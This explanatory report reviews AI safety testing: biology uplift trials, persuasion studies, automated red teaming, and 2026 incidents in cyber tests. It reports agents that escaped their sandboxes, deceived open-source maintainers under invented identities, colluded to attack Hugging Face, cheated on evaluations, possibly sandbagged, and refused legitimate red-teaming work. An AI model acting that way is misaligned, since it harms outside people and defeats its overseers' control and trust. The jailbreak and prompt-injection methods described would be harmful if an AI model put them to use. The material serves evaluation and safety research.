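AI companies rarely commit to such searches in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. No company scored above 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk, or on using red-team findings to revise its account of how harm could happen. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for emerging ones, but no framework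 set out a process for finding them.

These scores measure written commitments, so they can't show how much open-ended testing companies actually do. Anthropic, for example, described such testing in 2022 but left it out of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which Anthropic has since replaced. Still, a company can quietly drop a practice that it never promised to continue. Leaving out open-ended testing also matters because companies use their frameworks to decide which risks can delay a release. A danger that a tester discovers by accident may have no threshold, no required safeguard and nobody responsible for it.

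### Measuring uplift

In a trial, uplift is the difference in outcome between people who have the model and similar people who don't. If 15% of those with the model succeed and 10% of those without it do, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. OpenAI's "net new" criterion for frontier risks calls for this kind of comparison.

To measure uplift, researchers assign people at random to the group with AI or the comparison group. Otherwise the people who choose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI or those traits made the difference. They also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Search engines now display AI answers, so a group meant to have only the internet needs software to block them.

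On computer-based tasks, the uplift can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also outperformed experts who had internet access but no AI.

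The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. On a virology test in which experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices used older models, which probably explains some of the gap. Novices may also replace a good answer with a worse one because they can't recognise the good one.

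### The trial with 153 novices

A novice who can answer questions about growing cells may still be unable to grow them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do biology experiments in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

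The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose.

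The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

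Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

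After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. AI models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, although the main result alone does not establish this.

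### Why a small trial can miss real uplift

Suppose 10% of people would succeed without a model and 15% with it. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. Small effects require far more people than large ones because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table also shows how often a trial with 76 people per group, about the size of Hong and colleagues', would detect each effect.

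| True success rates | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | About 680 | 15% |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 41% |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 | 89% |

A trial of that size would miss the rise from 10% to 15% about 85% of the time, so the likely result would be "no significant difference" even though the model had increased the success rate by half. If 1,000 people attempted something dangerous, that increase would mean 50 more successes.

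Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, with the low success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains part of the problem. The chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so very few people finish, and one or two lucky participants can change the result. Multiplying the chances can also turn a modest benefit into a large one. If people had a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, 6.4% would complete all three. Raising each chance to 50% would nearly double that to 12.5%, an effect this trial would probably have missed.

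The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. If the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 40%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of the four who did.

### Hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to handle cells. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

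The models' mistakes mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the DNA assembly task with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory bench.

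The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the laboratory work could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

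Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio published both articles. The reanalysis shows that lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding novices back, but a new trial is needed to measure how much better they do with correct advice.

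### Persuasion experiments

Researchers can run much larger trials of persuasion, because participants need only a computer and a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and many then discussed it with a model trying to persuade them.

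The average persuasive condition moved people about 9 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move them about 16 points. Extra training for persuasion mattered more than tailoring arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

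Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied candidates instead of issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also from 2025. Two months before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

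People can change their survey answers without changing their votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent. Opinions also drift back, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. Outside an experiment, voters also hear replies from the other side and are not paid to listen.

Getting an audience is probably the biggest obstacle. If a conversation moves each person 10 points but only one voter in 100 has one, the average shift across the electorate is 0.1 points. The French network published nearly 9,000 articles but had almost no readers. But a popular chatbot that favoured one side would already have an audience, and a small shift can decide a close election.

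The persuasion experiments measure a small effect precisely, but they don't directly measure the harm that people fear. The laboratory trial had too few participants for a precise result, though it measured something much closer to the feared skill.

### Cost, secrecy and ethics

Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. A trial with 680 people in each group would need about 200,000 hours on the same schedule, plus laboratory space and staff. Expert probing is much cheaper. Ee and colleagues report that OpenAI hired 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour, which comes to $50,000 to $200,000.

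Secrecy makes the results harder to check, because a biologist who finds a dangerous answer can't publish the question, and other scientists can't repeat a test they haven't seen. Researchers can publish more when they use harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues described their methods and results in detail after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of their funders and had a representative on that board, but it had no authority over the trial's design.

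The substitutes also limit what a trial can show. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into distinct tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and connect the steps, which should make success less likely. But a determined attacker might work longer than eight weeks, or already know some biology.

An independent ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and the participants gave written consent and could leave and still be paid for the time they had worked. The hardest ethical question is whether to teach people skills that they could misuse. Using a harmless virus reduces the immediate danger, but some of the skills carry over to more dangerous work. A successful persuasion experiment raises a different problem because it changes people's political opinions, sometimes with false claims. Researchers can correct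 the false claims afterwards, but they can't be sure that this undoes the whole effect.

### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Hong and colleagues began their trial with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end. By the time the results came out in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. A trial large enough to detect modest uplift would take even longer to organise, unless it used several laboratories at once.

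Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests a cheaper way to keep such results current. Researchers could record where participants went wrong, put the same questions to each new model and check whether its advice has improved. An improvement would be good reason to run another trial. Researchers would still need to observe novices in the laboratory to find out whether they ask the right questions, notice the remaining errors and can follow the advice.

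## Can AI systems do the red teaming themselves?

AI systems can do much of the red teaming, and developers have good reason to let them, because expert probing and human trials are slow and cover only a few risks. An attacker model can write, run and score thousands of tests in an afternoon. There is more reason to doubt the scores than the attacks, because a fast search for a model's failures also finds cases that the scorer misjudges.

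### The basic loop

Automated red teaming is a loop. An attacker model proposes a test, such as a question or a planted instruction, and the target responds. A judge, which may be an AI model or an ordinary program, scores the response. The attacker uses the score to write its next test, and the loop continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

In an early example from DeepMind, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies. The most aggressive version drew them more than 40% of the time.

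However, that attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept asking it. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, which asked, for example, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

The loop did find failures that people might have missed, such as the chatbot giving out real phone numbers as its own. People and models also wrote different kinds of questions. Of those written by paid human adversaries, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's first batch. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

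### From single questions to whole campaigns

Later attackers revise a failed attempt after reading the target's reply and trying to work out why the attempt failed. Some pursue several revisions at once and drop the weak ones. Others build up to their goal over a conversation.

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more times. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office.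 After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would work against attackers whose methods weren't in the training.

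*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) automates the design of the red-teaming system itself. In each generation, it has GPT-5 write the code for several candidate systems, tries them on a small sample of harmful requests, gives the best one a full test and adds it to an archive that GPT-5 draws on for the next generation. The winning systems succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B. Those are small open models, but the systems also succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1 and 88% against GPT-5.2 without further adjustment. Their success rates were lowest against two Claude models, at 60% for Sonnet 3.5 and under 50% for Haiku 4.5.

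The process still depended on human ideas. When Yuan and colleagues removed a strong hand-designed system from the starting archive, the new designs stopped improving after the second generation.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can red-team AI systems, using 70 capture-the-flag puzzles in which the target is an AI system. A program checks the hidden text that the agent submits, so no AI judge can mislabel the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of 12 models available in early 2025, solved 43 puzzles (61%) at least once in ten runs, but succeeded in only 47% of its runs overall. Across all the models, the average success rate was 32% on easy puzzles, 11% on medium ones and 2% on hard ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are an early baseline.

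The paper also reports that agents were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard puzzles, which probably greatly overstates their advantage. The average human time for one puzzle was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days, so the human times almost certainly include nights, weekends and long periods when nobody was working on the problem. The agents' times cover only successful runs.

### Three hours against Llama Scout

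In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode, which also built AIRTBench, published a study of an agent that plans whole red-teaming campaigns (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). An operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them, scores the replies and writes a report. In about three hours, and without the operator writing any code, it carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in pursuit of 68 harmful goals.

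The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, but its own breakdown supports a lower figure. It lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, which gives a success rate of 62% if partial compliance counts as success. The 85% seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks, in which case at least 152 of the findings were refusals. The system also rated exactly 152 findings as low severity.

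Even the 62% figure is weak evidence about frontier models, because Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025. The same model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged them. Dheekonda and colleagues say their agent does weeks of work in hours, but they did not time experts on the same task, and they acknowledge that a full assessment would take days.

Dheekonda confirmed in an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the team had not contacted Meta before publication, although the paper reproduces some of the harmful outputs. Meta could not have recalled copies of the model people had already downloaded, but it could have warned the companies running them.

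### Who should criticise and who should attack

An attacker that revises its attempts has to explain why the last attack failed and write a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (October 2026), Kang, Rawls and colleagues tested whether the target itself should do either task. They used the simulated workplaces built by Chen and colleagues, in which a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Each comparison used the same underlying model for every role, but varied whether the task went to the session that had just faced the attack or to a separate one.

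| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target's session works well as a critic because it still contains the instructions, tool results and, in some systems, the reasoning that led to the decision. Removing the reasoning lowered the success rate of later attacks by 6 to 17 percentage points.

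Asking the same session to attack itself raised the share of tasks with a refusal from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusals don't explain the whole drop in attack success, though. One GPT-5.1 agent refused only 3.6% of the time, yet its success rate on direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. It apparently wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis called for. Kang and colleagues compare this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but say they cannot tell whether the model intended it.

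The obvious approach is to have the target explain its behaviour and a separate attacker use that explanation to attack it. A developer who lets a model red-team itself should also be wary of a low attack success rate, because the attacker may have held back.

The finding about criticism looks better supported than the one about attacking. On the newer GPT-5.5, the target's session beat the fully separate arrangement in three of four comparisons even when it wrote its own attacks. The mixed arrangement still did best in all four. The paper gives no margins of error, and its appendix lists the number of tasks and the attack budget as still to be reported. The 63.2% also comes from a test with privileged access, since a stranger who plants an instruction in an email normally can't ask the victim's agent why the instruction failed.

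### How a 5% error rate distorts the result

When successful attacks are rare, most of the attempts a judge flags as successful can be false positives, as with deepfake detectors, and this inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them (1%) succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures will flag 90 real successes and 495 false ones. The team will then report a success rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

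The table repeats the calculation for a much weaker target and for the original target after a fix that halves its true failure rate.

| True successes in 10,000 attempts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5,400 | 200 | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 5.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 5.4% | 8% |

The judge works reasonably well when most attacks succeed. When successes are rare, as they ideally are on a frontier model, the measured success rate mostly reflects the judge's errors. The fix in the last row halved the danger but barely changed the measured rate.

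A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the judge's real false-positive rate were 4% instead of the assumed 5%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of about 2.2%, more than twice as high.

Sending the flagged replies to a second judge helps more. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the real successes and about 25 of the false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be right. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) warns that this gain disappears when both judges make the same mistakes, which tends to happen when they are one model given two differently worded prompts.

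### How judges go wrong in practice

Many judges are worse than the one in the example. Noumi and colleagues put the false-positive rate of simple pattern-matching judges at roughly 30%. At that rate, if only 5% of attacks succeed, about six of every seven reported successes are false. In one of their tests, most of the "jailbreaks" were refusals that quoted the harmful request.

AI judges make similar mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two small Llama models. A human labeller found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and another missed fake news and fake reviews. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm, and the researchers treat their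 single labeller as a reference point, not as the truth. Only five of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed had developed their own definition of harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four AI judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so they would score better on a set with many obvious refusals. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successful attacks when a success rate is calculated. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

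The loop makes these errors worse, because an attacker that tries thousands of variants will eventually produce one that the judge mislabels. In one comparison in the same study, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

Yuan and colleagues checked AgenticRed for this problem. Five people assessed 200 replies, and the published agreement rates imply that they considered 52 of the attacks failures, 13 of which the judge had counted as successes. A second judge, which grades the quality of a harmful answer from 0 to 1, gave the attacks on Llama 2 an average of 0.58. Older methods scored 0.12 or less, so AgenticRed's improvement is real, but 0.58 is a more modest result than the 96% success rate suggests.

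Attacker models can also exploit the test environment. A real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that finds it. OpenAI's technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), notes that an attacker model can "cheat" by changing things no real adversary could reach. A program that checks the end state would still record a success, so the rules also have to limit what the model may change.

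Some errors make the target look safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming software often records an attempt as a failed attack when the judge could not score it, for example because the provider blocked the reply or it broke off partway. The attack may have been working in those cases. The researchers recommend reporting them separately as "unscoreable".

### Searches that keep finding the same thing

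The "invisible" problem remains. In one AgenticRed run, GPT-5 used attack templates in all ten generations and the same method of discouraging refusals in eight. Yuan and colleagues think GPT-5 kept reusing methods it had learned from published research.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that training the target alongside the attacker only delayed the loss of variety in attacks, even though an attack stops working once the target has learned to resist it. By the 24th round, attackers facing an updated target showed about as little variety as those whose target wasn't updated.

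Another remedy is to reward the attacker directly for variety. In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), this reward slightly reduced the attacker's success on the kinds of task it had trained on but raised its success on new kinds. In other experiments, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

Variety is also hard to measure. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for attacking agents, covered more and more combinations of risk category and attack strategy as it generated 1,500 tests. That is useful evidence of breadth, but only across predefined categories.

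### Attackers that refuse the work

A well-behaved model may refuse to help with red teaming because the request looks harmful. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent running a campaign sometimes declined legitimate work, and that the most heavily safeguarded models would not write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. His team had used Moonshot AI's model for this reason.

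Refusals can therefore mean that the risks that could do the most harm get the least testing. They can also lead testers to use a weaker model that complies instead of a stronger one that refuses. OpenAI avoided the problem by training a model specifically to carry out attacks, but few outside testers can do the same.

### Tools that also serve attackers

An AI system built for red teaming can also be used for real attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company for this reason, but Dreadnode has published its framework for anyone to install. Yuan and colleagues also plan to release their code and best systems, although they acknowledge that their method might make sophisticated jailbreaks easier to develop.

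Dheekonda defends his agent by arguing that the techniques are already public, so only access and scale change. This is true of the individual techniques, but the agent is attractive mainly because it reduces the skill and labour needed to combine them. Criminals lack that skill and labour too, and some of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026 were already running their agents on a freely available framework.

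Keeping GPT-Red secret has drawbacks too, because outsiders can't run it against other companies' models or check the 0.05% failure rate. Giving vetted testers access to the strongest tools seems better than either releasing them publicly or keeping them secret, especially for tools that work against models already in wide use.

### Where people are still needed

Automation works best when the goal is clear and a program can check the result, such as whether money left an account. It is also good for rerunning old attacks on every new version of a model, trying thousands of variants of a known weakness, and producing training examples. People could do all of this, but not at the same volume.

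It is harder to say whether humans or models are better at finding something new. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so models can find new routes to a known harm. A new kind of harm is harder for them to find, because the judge rewards only what people have specified.

Real attackers also choose their own goals and adapt to particular defences. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cites this as a reason to hold competitions in which people attack real models. Dheekonda likewise says that skilled people still do better than his agent at social engineering that depends on context, at combining exploits in new ways, and against systems with little history of attacks.

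People also need to judge how severe the findings are. Dreadnode's system gave the maximum score of 1.0 to both a complete ransomware program and a software engineer job advertisement that used gendered language. It put the advertisement one severity level lower, and an operator can overrule its ratings. But the Llama Scout campaign produced 232 findings rated critical, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 39 hours to check the critical findings from three hours of automated testing.

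## What goes wrong when capable agents are tested?

Testers measure the most an agent can do by giving it the freedom a real attacker would have and switching off the safeguards that would stop it. Both choices improve the measurement and make the test more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents had targeted real people or systems during cyber tests, although nobody had asked them to go outside the exercise.

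The missing safeguards mattered a great deal. After its own incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during a hacking exercise. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to what users of the public products will see, but a better one to what happens inside laboratories, where developers run such tests thousands of times.

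Agents reached the internet in three different ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| | AISI's test | Irregular's tests | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | Open, so that agents could download tools | None | None, apart from a channel for installing software |
| How agents reached real targets | They used the access they had | A configuration error had left the internet open | They exploited unknown flaws to get out |
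| Who noticed first | AISI's security team | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Apparently Hugging Face, the victim |
| Most direct remedy | Limits on what agents may do online | Checking the configuration before each test | Stronger isolation |

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an established cyber range with a new one. The models had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

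Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol in one of its 35. These are not reliable rates, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

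In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent.

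AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had found the malicious code in the run's records, stopped every related evaluation and isolated the machines. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, and the evaluation itself was not monitored.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and the agents kept looking for ways to solve it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but they didn't specify what the agents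 could use the internet for or include a ban on deceiving people. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only inside an isolated environment. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems.

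The institute also warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it has mixed evidence on whether the agents thought they were dealing with real people.

### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reports three incidents, all in test environments from Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra's ability to avoid detection. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet open.

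Anthropic's first search missed some records, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
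| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The four incidents involved seven runs, since Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Six of the seven were among the first 141,006 runs, a rate of about one in 23,500, so a few hundred trial runs would probably have revealed nothing. But the rate among runs that had an open connection could be much higher, and Anthropic doesn't say how many did.

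Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

Other developers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

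### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a set of runs on ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack flawed software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which had no open internet connection and were supposed to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for each other, then a way onto the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90%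 took part.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by a shortcut, but they had read about the test online and believed a scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

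Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Others had doubts but went along with the other agents. One agent noted that its instructions didn't cover an outside company, but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. GPT-6 Astra later made a similar mistake in AISI's simulations when it treated an automated message as approval.

OpenAI had plenty of warning. Agents had first left each other messages during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, the agents overloaded a shared system and caused an outage. The repair also erased the agents' message board, which the people leading the response didn't know existed. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

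Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning but hadn't used it on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

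METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI chose the period and agreed the seven questions that the researchers could investigate, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. The broad account is probably sound, since OpenAI's own report agrees with it, but the counts are estimates.

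### What cheating does to a score

On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The study defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a route the task should not allow. Nobody had told the models in AISI's cyber tests to cheat. An AI monitor read the trajectories from those tests and labelled each attempt.

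Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the monitor misses some attempts. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

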